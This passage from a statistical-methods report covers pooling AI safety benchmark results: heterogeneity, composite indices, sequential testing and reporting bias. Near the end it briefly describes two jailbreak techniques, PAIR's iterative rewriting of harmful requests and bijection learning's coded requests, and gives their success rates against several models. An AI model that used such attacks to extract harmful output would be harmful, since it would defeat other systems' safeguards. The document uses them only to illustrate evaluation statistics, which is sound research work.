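1. The common-effect average is −51.04/35.40 = −1.442, which is a failure rate of 19.1%. Its 95% confidence interval is 14.5% to 24.7%.
2. Q is 11.58 + 3.20 + 7.42 = 22.20, while chance alone would give about 2. I² is therefore 20.20/22.20, or 91%.
3. τ² is 20.20/(35.40 − 16.02) = 1.04.
4. The random-effects average is −4.968/2.564 = −1.938, or 12.6%. Its standard error is 0.624, so its 95% confidence interval is 4.1% to 32.9%.
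5. The prediction interval is −1.938 ± 4.30 × √(1.04 + 0.39), which runs from 0.1% to 96%.

A fourth misuse benchmark could therefore give almost any result.

### Why the average misleads

None of the three observed rates is inside the common-effect confidence interval. The interval is narrow because the calculation assumes that the benchmarks share one true rate, which they clearly don't.

The 19% figure also depends on choices unrelated to the AI model. Benchmark C gets 59% of the weight because, on the log-odds scale, estimates become more precise as the failure rate rises toward 50%. On the percentage scale, low rates look most precise, and the same method gives 9%. If benchmark C had 1,000 items and the same 30% failure rate, the log-odds average would rise to 28%.

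The random-effects average avoids most of this, but it treats the three benchmarks as a random sample of possible misuse benchmarks. Researchers build benchmarks to expose particular weaknesses, and often make them hard for the models available at the time. The email company therefore can't use the 13% failure rate on "the average misuse benchmark" to estimate how often its agent will do harm.

Averaging doesn't remove bias either. Deeks and colleagues point out that a random-effects average is right only if the biases in the individual results cancel out. For the translated requests that Nguyen and colleagues tested, averaging the success rates from keyword matching and the much stricter Qwen judge would give 49%, which matches neither method's result.

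The prediction interval is wide in large part because there are so few benchmarks. If the average and τ² were known exactly, 95% of the true rates would be between about 2% and 52%. Deeks and colleagues recommend prediction intervals when there are about five results or more, since with fewer the interval can be much too wide or too narrow. The range of 0.1% to 96% is best read as a warning that three results this different can't be used to predict a fourth.

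Adding benchmarks would make the average more precise but not much more useful. With a hundred benchmarks and the same spread, the confidence interval for the average would narrow to about 10–15%, but the true rates would still range from about 2% to 52%. A reader who saw only the confidence interval would badly underestimate how much the rates differ between benchmarks.

I² can be misread in a similar way because it depends on the size of the tests. With 1,000 items per benchmark and the same failure rates, it would rise from 91% to 99%, although τ² would hardly change. Large automated benchmarks will often have a very high I² even when the differences between them are too small to matter.

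Reviewers should choose between a fixed-effect and a random-effects model based on which assumptions are plausible, and Deeks and colleagues advise against basing the choice on a test for heterogeneity. A fixed-effect model assumes that all the studies share one true rate, which is rarely plausible for safety benchmarks. Medical reviewers have often ignored variation between studies. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* looked at 31 Cochrane reviews that hadn't used a random-effects model and found potentially moderate or large heterogeneity in 26.

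When results differ this much, reviewers should first check the data. A column of scores that runs in the wrong direction, as the AgentDojo column discussed earlier may do, can produce severe heterogeneity by itself. Reviewers can then look for an explanation, such as different judges or kinds of misuse. Meta-regression, which relates the results to such features, usually needs at least ten results for each feature. Three benchmarks are too few, because some feature will always seem to explain the differences between them. If reviewers find no credible explanation, it is better to report the three rates without an average.

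Perfect scores cause a separate problem because the log odds of zero failures are undefined. A common fix is to add half a failure and half a success, which turns a perfect score into a failure rate of about 1% on 50 items but 0.25% on 200. The email company's limit is 1%, so the fix could determine whether a model appears to meet it. A statistical model that works directly with the counts doesn't need this fix.

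### Comparing models on the same items

Medical meta-analyses usually pool differences between treatments. Hospitals may have very different death rates, but if a drug cuts the odds of death by a similar proportion in each, their trials give consistent estimates of its effect. In a Cochrane training example with five trials of organised inpatient rehabilitation, the published weights imply a between-trial variance (τ²) of only about 0.03.

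Benchmark reviewers can do the same by comparing two AI models. Suppose a second model fails 8, 22 and 46 items on benchmarks A, B and C. Its odds of failure are 2.09, 2.07 and 1.99 times those of the first model. The failure rates still vary widely between benchmarks, but the odds ratios are nearly equal, so an average of 2.0 describes all three fairly well.

The choice of scale still matters. The differences look inconsistent in percentage points (4, 10 and 16). Deeks and colleagues report that relative measures such as odds ratios tend to be more consistent across medical trials than absolute differences. But an odds ratio of 2 doesn't show whether either model meets the company's 1% limit.

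Unlike in this example, many real benchmarks rank the same models differently. Pooling the differences between models' scores corrects for one benchmark being harder than another for every model, but it can't resolve the disagreement that arises when one model is better at refusing scams and the other is better at ignoring planted instructions.

If both models took exactly the same items, reviewers can also compare them item by item. On benchmark B, the first model fails 12 items and the second fails 22. If they have 10 of these failures in common, their results differ on only 14 items: 12 that only the second model fails and two that only the first fails. The difference of 10 percentage points then has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. If the reviewers treated the two scores as unrelated samples, the margin would be just over 10 points, and they couldn't rule out that the models are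 equally safe.

McNemar's test uses only those 14 items. If the models were equally safe, each item would be equally likely to favor either model, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen about 1.3% of the time.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) uses this design to test a safety prompt for medical language models. Its main measure, fixed in advance, is the difference in risk between the standard and added prompts on the same cases. The paper estimates uncertainty by resampling the pairs 10,000 times and separately tests whether the effect varies between models.

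When models are scored on the same domains, ignoring that pairing can hide real differences between them. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) scored 20 models in each of ten safety domains. An overall test suggested that the models differed (p = 0.04), but no pair differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The test's reported degrees of freedom show that it treated each model's ten domain scores as independent repeats of the same measurement, so the large differences between easy and hard domains counted as noise. Comparing the models within each domain would have removed much of that noise and might have revealed clear differences between some pairs.

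### A real meta-analysis, within one study

No published meta-analysis seems to have pooled safety scores from different papers. The closest example is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), which examines how rating scales and ways of selecting training data affect fine-tuned models. For each condition, it uses a random-effects model to pool the differences between fine-tuned and control models across several model architectures, and it estimates τ² by the same method as the constructed example.

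These results come from one research team, so they avoid many of the differences in judges and set-ups found between published studies. Here τ² describes how much the effect of the training varies between AI models. It does not measure whether the effect would be the same on other benchmarks.

Even within one study, an average can combine opposite effects. On MMLU, which served only as a check on the models' general knowledge, training with a two-point rating scale raised one model's score by 1.0 point and lowered another's by 1.9. Someone choosing between those two models needs the separate results.

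### Many models and repeated prompts

So far, the calculations have treated every result as independent. In practice, one benchmark supplies results for dozens of AI models, and several benchmarks may contain the same prompts. A multilevel model handles this by giving each source of variation its own term:

log odds of failure = overall level + AI model + benchmark + AI model × benchmark + prompt

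The benchmark term captures how hard a benchmark is for all the models. The model-by-benchmark term captures when one model does unusually well or badly on one benchmark. If this term varies a lot, the ranking of models depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. The prompt term captures how hard a prompt is. If a prompt appears in two benchmarks, both share that term, so the statistical model doesn't count the repeat as new evidence.

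*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes a prompt term because each prompt appeared in several conditions, with and without web search and over repeated runs, so answers to the same prompt were related.

Another option is to resample the prompts. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on the same 200 questions, which gave 6,800 answers in each test condition but still only 200 questions. The analysis drew 1,000 new samples of 200 questions and recalculated the results each time. The interval it reports for the average over all models is the mean of the 34 models' own intervals, so it describes the uncertainty of a typical model's score, not of the average score.

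Both methods need the result for each prompt, but most reports publish only totals. When only totals are available, reviewers can group benchmarks that share prompts, assume a correlation between their errors, and repeat the analysis with several other values. A conclusion that holds only at a correlation of zero is not reliable.

### Synthesis without pooling

Reviewers who decide against averaging results still need a method for synthesizing them. *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024) describes three acceptable alternatives, each of which answers a narrower question than a meta-analysis. The last column of the table shows them applied to the two constructed models.

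| Method | Question | Answer for benchmarks A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Median and range | How widely do the results vary? | The first model's median failure rate is 12%, with a range of 4% to 30% |
| Counting directions | Does one model tend to do better? | The first model is safer on all three, but this would happen by chance a quarter of the time if neither direction were more likely |
| Combining p-values | Is the first model safer on at least one benchmark? | Probably yes (one-sided p = 0.002, with unpaired tests) |

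Counting how many benchmarks show a difference in each direction ignores the size of the differences, so this method needs many benchmarks. Even if all the differences are in the same direction, a two-sided test needs at least six benchmarks to reach significance at the 5% level. Combining p-values is more sensitive, but a small combined p-value may be due to a single benchmark.

McKenzie and Brennan reject the popular shortcut of counting significant results. With unpaired, two-sided tests, the two models differ significantly only on benchmark C. A reviewer who counted significant results could therefore report a difference on only one of three benchmarks, even though the odds ratio is close to 2 on all three.

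McKenzie and Brennan note that objections to pooling diverse studies apply equally to methods that don't average results. For example, the median of a refusal rate and a blackmail rate would be as uninformative as their average, because the two rates measure different things.

Ulurmak and Kurban use a structured comparison in words, asking whether several studies found the same problem under comparable conditions, whether later work narrowed or contradicted the finding, and which test details could explain disagreements. When a report omits such details, they draw a narrower conclusion from it. This method suits benchmark results that differ in many ways, though two reviewers could easily weigh the same studies differently. A protocol should therefore state in advance which comparisons count and in what order the review will present them.

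#### Profiles by risk

A profile reports a separate result for each kind of harm. Reviewers who use one must assume that results within each kind of harm can be combined, but they don't have to decide how many insults are as bad as one set of instructions for a weapon.

Maple and colleagues publish such results for the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. Without jailbreaks, the eight models responded unsafely to 1.56% of prompts about violent crimes, 3.65% of those about indiscriminate weapons, and 20.31% of those about sexual content. With jailbreaks, the rates for all hazards were between 14.78% and 22.66%. The rate fell only for sexual content, to 17.67%. Jailbreaks therefore raised the rate most in some of the categories where the models had been safest, which the overall rise does not show.

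The average safety score across the 20 models evaluated was 73.2%. The six best models all averaged above 83%, but none gave safe responses more than half the time on privacy and impersonation. A company whose agent reads customers' emails would want to know the privacy result before looking at any average.

Reporting results as a profile across categories makes each result less precise. The MLCommons percentages without jailbreaks are consistent with 24 prompts per hazard, which would give 192 responses from the eight models. The 1.56% for violent crimes would then represent three unsafe responses. The 192 responses are also not independent, because all eight models received the same prompts. If responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, the 192 responses would contain about as much information as 62 independent ones. Small differences between categories may therefore be due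 to chance.

### Estimating a hidden trait

A latent-trait model treats test results as signs of something that nobody can observe directly. In the simplest version, each AI model has a trait level θ and each item a difficulty b:

log odds of passing = θ − b

The method can compare models that took partly different items, because it adjusts for item difficulty. A model that passed 70% of a hard test may have a higher θ than one that passed 80% of an easy test. This would be useful for a living review, where hardly any two models have taken the same set of tests. It works only if enough shared models or items link the tests.

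It also assumes that one trait explains all the results, that items differ only in difficulty, and that once the trait is known, passing one item doesn't help predict the result on another. Near-duplicate prompts violate the last assumption. The single-trait assumption fails for refusal and over-refusal, and Desai and colleagues warn that it probably fails for some other benchmarks.

Even when such a model fits well, the trait it measures may not be the one the reviewer has in mind. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined models that estimate several hidden abilities from benchmark scores, and found that the main factor was often a stand-in for the size of the AI model. Kearns proposed a version in which size influences the abilities, the abilities influence the scores, and the scores can contain measurement error. This version fitted a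 large set of leaderboard results better than ordinary factor models did, and predicted unseen tests better than methods based on size.

Those were ability tests, so the method may not work as well for safety. Developers of closed models also seldom disclose model size, which is needed for the correction. A review should treat a latent "safety" score as exploratory until someone has tested it against behaviour outside the benchmarks used to build it.

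### A single safety index

A composite index uses a fixed formula, usually a weighted sum, to combine several scores that may measure different things. This assumes that the weights reflect how much each part matters, and that a good score on one part can make up for a bad score on another.

The best argument for an index is that people have to choose between models. The email company can buy only one, so it has to weigh refusals against resistance to hijacking. Without an index, it may go by the first score in the table or the developer's announcement. Either choice implicitly weights the evidence, whereas an index with published weights lets people criticise and change them. An index also makes it harder for a developer to promote its one good score.

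Disagreement about the weights may not change which model ranks first. The table of four models near the start of this report has scores for AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge's harmless records. With equal weights, o3-mini gets 0.87, GPT-4.1-nano 0.72, Mistral-Large 0.52 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.42. If the weight of one benchmark changes and the other two share the rest equally, o3-mini stays first unless AgentHarm gets more than 86% of the weight or InjecAgent more than 79%. People with quite different priorities could therefore agree on o3-mini among these four models and on these three benchmarks.

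The order is less stable lower in the ranking. Llama overtakes GPT-4.1-nano once AgentHarm gets about 60% of the weight. A developer who wanted to promote either model could find defensible weights that put it ahead.

A more serious objection is that some failures can't be offset. If an agent leaks customer data, rarely refusing harmless questions doesn't make up for it. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, penalizes very low scores more heavily. It cuts Llama's result from 0.42 to 0.22. But it still lets high scores partly offset low ones, and it gives any model with a single zero a total of zero.

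An index can also be used for safetywashing, and developers can raise it by improving whichever part is easiest to train. For reasons like these, Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting ability, safety behaviour and openness about governance separately.

A general safety index is harder to justify in a living synthesis because the readers use models for different purposes. An index for one stated use is easier to defend. The company could first exclude every model that fails its 1% limit, then rank the rest with weights chosen for email work. The review should also show how far the weights can change before the ranking changes.

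### Running the same tests again

Medical reviewers can sometimes avoid the limits of published totals by collecting the original data on every patient. In *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis*, Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues (2026) explain that such data let reviewers check the records, apply the same definitions throughout and study how a treatment's effect varies between patients. They also recommend choosing the studies and planning the analysis before anyone knows the results. One group did this for trials of oxygen levels in premature babies.

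To make benchmark results easier to combine, evaluators can run a common set of benchmarks on a common set of models, using the same prompts, settings and judges, and save each model's output and score for every item. Reviewers can then make paired comparisons, remove duplicate prompts and fit multilevel statistical models. They can also rescore the saved outputs if a judge turns out to be unreliable.

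The best example so far is the study by Desai and colleagues, who ran every test at the same randomness setting, sampled 1,000 items from larger benchmarks, and released the outputs and scores. Someone with a new benchmark could run it on some of the same models and compare the results at fairly low cost.

Rerunning all the models with a shared set-up relies on that set-up being fair to every model and relevant to the people who will use the results. A model that depends on a particular prompt format may do badly for reasons unrelated to safety, and a mistake in the shared judge affects every score. Desai and colleagues ran only single exchanges, so their data can't show which model would handle a mailbox best.

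Reviewers also can't rerun tests on a model that its developer has withdrawn, or run a private test whose prompts are too dangerous to publish. In medicine, review teams that can't get patient-level data sometimes ask the investigators for results calculated in an agreed way. A developer could likewise run an agreed analysis on its private items and supply counts for each type of prompt. Outsiders still couldn't check the outputs, but the figures would be easier to combine than the results the developer chose to publish.

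Seidler and colleagues describe ALL-IN, an approach in which studies share their data continuously so the meta-analysis can always be up to date. A benchmark version could test each new model on the common set the day it is released. For the email company's question, even a modest set of agent tests run this way would probably be more useful than a sophisticated average of published scores.

### False positives from repeated updates

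Suppose two AI models are equally safe, and a review team compares them every month using all the data so far. It announces a difference if the p-value is below 0.05. The first analysis has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Each later analysis could also produce one, although the risks don't simply add up because later analyses reuse the earlier data. If each month adds the same amount of data, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five analyses, 19% after ten and 25% after 20.

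The risk of finding false differences grows with the number of models compared. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so if all were equally safe, testing each pair once at the 5% level, without correcting for multiple comparisons, would produce nine or ten false differences on average.

Sequential methods limit the total risk over all the updates. Simmonds, Elliott and colleagues compared four of them in *Statistical methods for updating meta-analyses* (2017). The best known is trial sequential analysis, which works like this:

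1. The team chooses the smallest difference worth detecting and calculates how much data it needs, with an allowance for heterogeneity.
2. At each update, it divides the estimated difference by its standard error to get z.
3. It compares z with a boundary that is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. With five equally spaced analyses, z has to exceed 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and finally 2.04. An ordinary test would use 1.96 each time.
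4. If z never crosses the boundary by the time the team has enough data, it concludes that any difference is smaller than the one it chose.

Sequential meta-analysis, the second method, tracks the amount of statistical information, which can fall after an update if the new results reveal more heterogeneity. The Shuster method uses a constant boundary, about 2.41 for five analyses, and requires the team to estimate the number of updates in advance. The fourth method reduces z by a penalty at each update. It is named after the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far running totals can stray by chance.

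The delay can be considerable. Simmonds and colleagues applied the methods to 23 trials of a treatment for bleeding stomach ulcers. An ordinary meta-analysis became significant after four trials. Trial sequential analysis and sequential meta-analysis needed 10 and 11 trials to reach a firm conclusion, and the other two methods needed 16 or 17. The full set of trials suggested that the treatment halved the risk, so in this case the early result was right and the more cautious methods would only have delayed the conclusion. In Cochrane-supported simulations, trial sequential analysis and sequential meta-analysis controlled errors about equally well.

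Juul, Nielsen and colleagues (2020) planned to use trial sequential analysis and data on individual patients in *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19*, a living review with weekly searches. They noted that another living project on the same subject had no method for handling repeated statistical tests.

Simmonds and colleagues consider ordinary updating sufficient if a review only presents the best current estimate and readers know it may change. Sequential methods matter more when someone will act on a finding. For example, they are needed if a buyer will switch suppliers as soon as one model is "significantly safer", but not for a monthly table of injection rates.

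Benchmark reviewers often have a simpler option, because they can produce new data themselves. They can decide in advance how many items they need to detect a difference that matters, run both models on all of them, and test for a difference once. If monthly monitoring suggests that one model has become safer, they can check the finding on new items that weren't used in the monitoring.

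## Results that are never reported

Suppose a developer tests a new model on five prompt injection benchmarks, gets good results on two and bad results on three, and publishes only the good ones. A review team could find both published results sound, combine them correctly, and still give the email company a figure that is much too low. This distortion is called reporting bias, and it arises when people decide whether to publish a result based on what it shows.

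Medical researchers have documented unreported results for decades. Page, Sterne and colleagues (2020) report in *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses* that studies with statistically significant results are more likely to be published, and tend to be published sooner. They also cite a comparison of 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the trials' plans. Results were missing for 42% of the planned outcomes.

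### What can be missing

Reporting bias can affect a review of benchmarks in three ways. Researchers may not publish a study at all, for example because a new attack didn't work. They may leave a benchmark out of a published study, as when a system card gives a model's refusal rate on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. Or they may try many configurations and report the best one as if it were typical.

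*ROB-ME*, by Page, Sterne and colleagues, presents a tool for judging whether missing evidence has biased a meta-analysis. It covers missing studies and missing results within published studies. It leaves cherry-picked results to tools such as RoB 2, because reviewers have a result to assess in those cases. The adapted tool for benchmarks likewise assesses cherry-picked results in its domain on the reported result.

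A result may be missing because the testers never ran the benchmark, or because they ran it and found the outputs unusable, so a gap doesn't prove that anyone hid anything. According to training slides from Cochrane (2021), researchers suspected selective non-reporting in 50% of the studies that lacked a review's main benefit outcome, and in 63% of those that lacked its main harm outcome. Many gaps seemed to have another explanation, even in a field where selective non-reporting is a known problem.

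Developers also do much of their safety testing without published benchmarks. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said their companies relied on internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and user feedback. Five interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that some of the most relevant evidence would never appear in a results table.

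### Attackers gain from high rates, developers from low ones

In drug trials, most people with a stake in the result want the drug to work, so reviewers can usually guess which way the missing results would move the average. For attack success rates, the direction depends on who ran the test. Researchers who introduce an attack benefit from reporting a high rate, while developers benefit from reporting a low one in their system cards. Researchers who introduce a benchmark probably also benefit from high failure rates, since a test that every model passes is harder to publish.

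Selective reporting can have a large effect even if every measurement is made honestly. Suppose a model's true attack success rate is 10%, and someone tests it ten times with 100 fresh prompts each time. On average, the lowest of the ten results will be just under 6% and the highest just under 15%, by chance alone. A developer could publish only the lowest result, and an attack researcher only the highest.

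An average over system cards and attack papers could therefore be too low or too high, depending on how many of each the review contains, and the two biases would cancel only by chance. It's safer to show the two groups separately and note whether each reporter would benefit from a higher or lower result.

### How medical reviewers look for missing trials

Reviewers usually start with a funnel plot. Each study is a dot, with its estimated effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis. The most precise studies are at the top. Small studies are imprecise, so they scatter widely at the bottom, and the dots form an upside-down funnel. If researchers have left small, disappointing trials unpublished, one of the bottom corners will be empty.

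Egger's test turns this impression into a number. If y is a study's effect and SE its standard error, the test fits the line

y/SE = a + b × (1/SE).

When small and large studies agree on average, the line passes close to the origin, so a is near zero. If a is far from zero, the funnel is lopsided.

Two other methods try to correct the average. Trim-and-fill estimates how many results are missing from the thin side of the funnel and temporarily removes the same number of extreme results from the full side. It then recalculates the centre and puts the removed results back, along with a mirror image of each. Selection models describe how the chance of publication depends on a result, usually its p-value. If researchers published non-significant results only a third as often as significant ones, each published non-significant result would in effect count as three.

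Page and colleagues warn that a lopsided funnel plot can have many causes besides suppressed results. Small trials may be less rigorous, or may treat sicker patients who benefit more. Page and colleagues recommend using the corrections only to see how much a conclusion might change, because few of the methods have been tested on cases where the missing results were known.

### Why these methods fail on benchmark rates

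A funnel plot is informative only if nothing else links the size of a result to its standard error. For a failure rate, arithmetic links the two. The standard error of the log odds is the square root of the variance used earlier for averaging, so it depends on the number of failures as well as the number of items. The three constructed benchmarks from that calculation all have 100 items, but their standard errors differ considerably:

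| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Benchmark C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Log odds | −3.18 | −1.99 | −0.85 |
| Standard error of the log odds | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Standard error of the rate, in percentage points | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In a funnel plot of the log odds, any set of 100-item benchmarks with failure rates below 50% would line up from bottom left to top right, even if no results were missing. Here, benchmark A is at the bottom left and benchmark C at the top right. The empty bottom right corner is therefore not evidence that anyone suppressed imprecise results with high failure rates.

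If the reviewers plot percentages instead, the 4% result becomes the most precise and moves to the top. The same three results then leave the bottom left corner empty, which makes it look as if someone had suppressed *low* failure rates rather than high ones.

With more benchmarks, Egger's test gives a stronger false signal of missing results. For example, if a model fails 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 40 items on ten benchmarks of 100 items each, the test on the log odds gives p < 0.001, although no results are missing.

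Trim-and-fill can then add results that no such benchmark could produce. Suppose it removed benchmark A, centred the funnel on B and C, and added A's mirror image. The added result would have a failure rate of about 67% and a standard error of 0.51, but a real 100-item benchmark with that failure rate has a standard error of 0.21.

Health researchers have the same problem when they pool simple proportions. *Prevalence of Spina Bifida among Newborns in Africa* warns that funnel plots and Egger's test become less reliable for proportions below 5% or above 95%. Many attack success rates for recent models are below 5%. *Magnitude of standard precautions practices among healthcare workers in health facilities* cites methodologists who advise against using these tests on proportions, but still uses them. In its analysis, Egger's test was significant and trim-and-fill indicated missing studies.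 Studies may be missing, but the tests can't establish that.

One way to break the link is to use the sample size instead of the standard error. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, a meta-analysis of psychology experiments, does this by repeating Egger's test with one divided by the number of participants. For benchmarks, this removes the artefact but may leave nothing to test, because if every benchmark has 100 items, all the dots on the funnel plot are at the same height.

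Even when benchmarks differ in size, there is little reason to expect results from small ones to go unreported more often than results from large ones. A small clinical trial is easier to abandon than a large one, which has many staff, patients and funders waiting for the results. But someone who runs an automated benchmark can discard 5,000 results as easily as 50.

Two further problems would remain even with a better measure of precision:

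- Page and colleagues advise against testing for asymmetry with fewer than about ten trials, because the tests would usually miss it. Reviewers seldom have ten comparable results for one model.
- Real differences between benchmarks can hide any pattern. In the constructed example, the true log odds vary between benchmarks with a standard deviation of about 1.0, which is two to five times the standard error of each result. Page and colleagues note that the minimum number of studies may be well above ten when results vary this much.

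Selection models face a separate problem because a benchmark rate has no natural p-value. A drug trial tests whether the drug differs from a placebo, but nobody decides whether to publish a 4% attack success rate by testing whether it differs from zero. Reviewers could assume that publication depends on the rate itself, but they would have to guess how, and they would need opposite rules for developers and attack papers.

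The methods are more defensible for comparing two models across many benchmarks of different sizes. Page and colleagues recommend modified versions of Egger's test for odds ratios, because the original gives false alarms there too. But those versions were designed for randomised trials, so I would treat a positive result on benchmarks as a reason to look for specific gaps.

### A grid with the gaps marked

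ROB-ME also relies mainly on looking for specific gaps. Page and colleagues ask reviewers to make a table with a row for each study and a column for each meta-analysis, and to record whether a result is available and, if not, why. A benchmark review can use models as rows and benchmarks as columns. The grid below uses invented figures for three successive models from one developer.

| | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Obeys planted instructions | Leaks private data |
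|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (2024) | 95% | 12% | 9% | Benchmark did not exist |
| Model 2 (2025) | 97% | 15% | 4% | 6% |
| Model 3 (2026) | 99% | Missing | 1% | "Improved", no figure |

The blank for Model 1 is no cause for suspicion, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. The missing figure for Model 3 is more suspicious. The developer reported over-refusal for both earlier models, it had been rising, and people usually measure it alongside refusal. ROB-ME treats it as a warning sign when a study reports one result but omits another that is usually measured with it. For example, a trial that reports deaths from one cause but not total deaths must have counted all deaths.

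Saying that a result "improved" without giving a figure resembles another sign on the list, which is describing a result only in words while giving full figures for more favourable ones. A third sign is publishing a combined score in place of separate results that the investigators had said they would report. A developer that used to publish refusal and privacy scores and now publishes only a "safety average" would fit that pattern.

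Reviewers then have to decide whether the gap matters for their conclusion. They don't need the missing over-refusal rate to judge whether Model 3 obeys planted instructions. But if they recommend Model 3 for answering customers, they should state how high Model 3's over-refusal rate would have to be before Model 2 became the better choice. If 20% would be enough, they can't recommend Model 3 with any confidence, because Model 2's rate was already 15%.

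### What developers stop reporting

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models. They rated how much detail each report gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 3 (a well-documented test). Meta reported bias tests in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only mentioned them vaguely for its most recent model. Reports from Google and Anthropic showed similar declines.

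The team also interviewed ten people at organisations that develop models, and their explanations differed. One said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. But others pointed to a lack of good methods, especially for privacy and the working conditions of people who label data. An empty cell could therefore mean that a developer was hiding something or didn't know how to measure it.

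The decline is also less clear across the industry than within some companies. Average detail on bias fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third. Average detail on sensitive content, the subject closest to most safety benchmarks, rose from 0.55 to 1.36. The mix of developers changes each quarter, which is a good reason to compare each developer with its own past.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues found a much larger difference between developers' reports, which averaged 0.77, and third-party reports, which averaged 2.64. Part of this difference comes from how they collected the reports. They searched for third-party reports by subject, so one that didn't cover privacy would not appear under privacy, while a developer's report that didn't cover privacy scored zero.

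Reporting habits also differ between developers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face. It found that 75.2% had documentation with safety-specific fields, but the safety sections often contained only general warnings, with no test protocol. The amount of documentation depended more on who made the model than on how many people downloaded it. A newly missing result from a developer that used to report thoroughly is more suspicious than a missing result from one that documents every model thinly.

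Results of outside tests can also go unreported, because the developer often controls publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that the results of third-party audits mostly reach the public through system cards, which often give few details about methods and sometimes don't name the tester. Reviewers should therefore ask who decided to publish a result, as well as who ran the test.

### One reporter, or two who disagree

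Reviewers can compare a developer's score with an outsider's if both have tested the model on the same benchmark, but this is seldom the case. Reuel and colleagues found 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in Evaluation Cards, the project that organises records from a public results database, and only one party had reported results for 98.2% of them.

When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores often differed. Reuel and colleagues found 181 such groups of results, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range. They also found that only 7.2% of all model-benchmark pairs with several reporters contain such a difference, but many of those pairs probably have no metric that two organisations reported in comparable form, so the software had nothing to flag. The 51.9% better measures how often organisations disagree when their scores can be compared,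 but it comes from a small part of the database.

Neither figure measures suppression. The 5% threshold ignores sampling error, which can be large on short tests. If two testers each used a different set of 100 items and the true score was 50%, their results would differ by more than five percentage points over 40% of the time. With 1,000 items each, their results would differ by that much about 2% of the time.

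Set-up can produce much larger differences. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, scores from three organisations ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the database lists scores for "Llama 3.2" of 20.9% from one organisation and 61.8% from another. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two scores may be for different models.

Paired results are more informative when the developer's score is nearly always the more favourable one. If a developer and outsiders tested the same model on ten benchmarks and the developer's figure looked safer on nine, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The developer might still have a good explanation, such as having tested the complete product with its safeguards on. Reviewers should therefore match the safeguards, the number of attempts and the judge before interpreting such a split.

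Published records often don't contain enough information to repeat a benchmark test. Reuel and colleagues looked for the basic settings needed to do so in the records for 180 model-benchmark pairs that had both first-party and third-party results. The developers' records contained none of these settings, and the third parties' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

Pairs also miss the most worrying cases, because they exist only where the developer published a result. To look for unpublished results, a review team could use third-party scores to compare a model's rank on the benchmarks the developer reported with its rank on those the developer left out. If the model ranks third on the reported benchmarks and twelfth on the others, the developer may have chosen to publish only favorable results. Or it may have focused on reducing the harms it reports on, so the pattern is only a reason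 to ask for the missing figures.

Evaluation Cards reports that only 0.8% of safety results came solely from developers, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. The low share doesn't mean that outsiders check nearly everything developers find out about safety, because the database can't include results that developers kept private. The share would also be low if developers published few scores on public safety benchmarks.

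### The best attack variant and the average one

Selective reporting within a study is easier to measure, because the researchers often already have all the results. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) point out that most jailbreaks have settings, such as a prompt template or a number of rounds, and that papers commonly emphasise the success rate for the best combination. They propose two measures to publish beside it.

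The Variant Sensitivity Measure is (best − mean)/best, where "best" and "mean" are the highest and average success rates over all the variants tested. It is zero if every variant works equally well, and close to one if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of prompts for which at least one variant succeeded.

Two attacks were tested on 100 prompts from HarmBench. In PAIR, a second model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request based on the target model's answers. In bijection learning, the attacker uses examples to teach the target a code, then sends the request in that code.

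| Attack and target | Variants | Best | Mean | Variant Sensitivity Measure | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

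A reader who took the best result as typical would overestimate how well the bijection attack works on Mistral by a factor of five. But a persistent attacker could do better than the best result, since each of the 100 prompts worked in at least one variant.

For the email company, the best variant's success rate is the right figure if attackers know which variant works best. If they pick a variant blindly, the right figure is closer to the mean rate, and if they can try them all, it is Union Coverage. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal accept that the best variant's rate is meaningful and want papers to keep reporting it.

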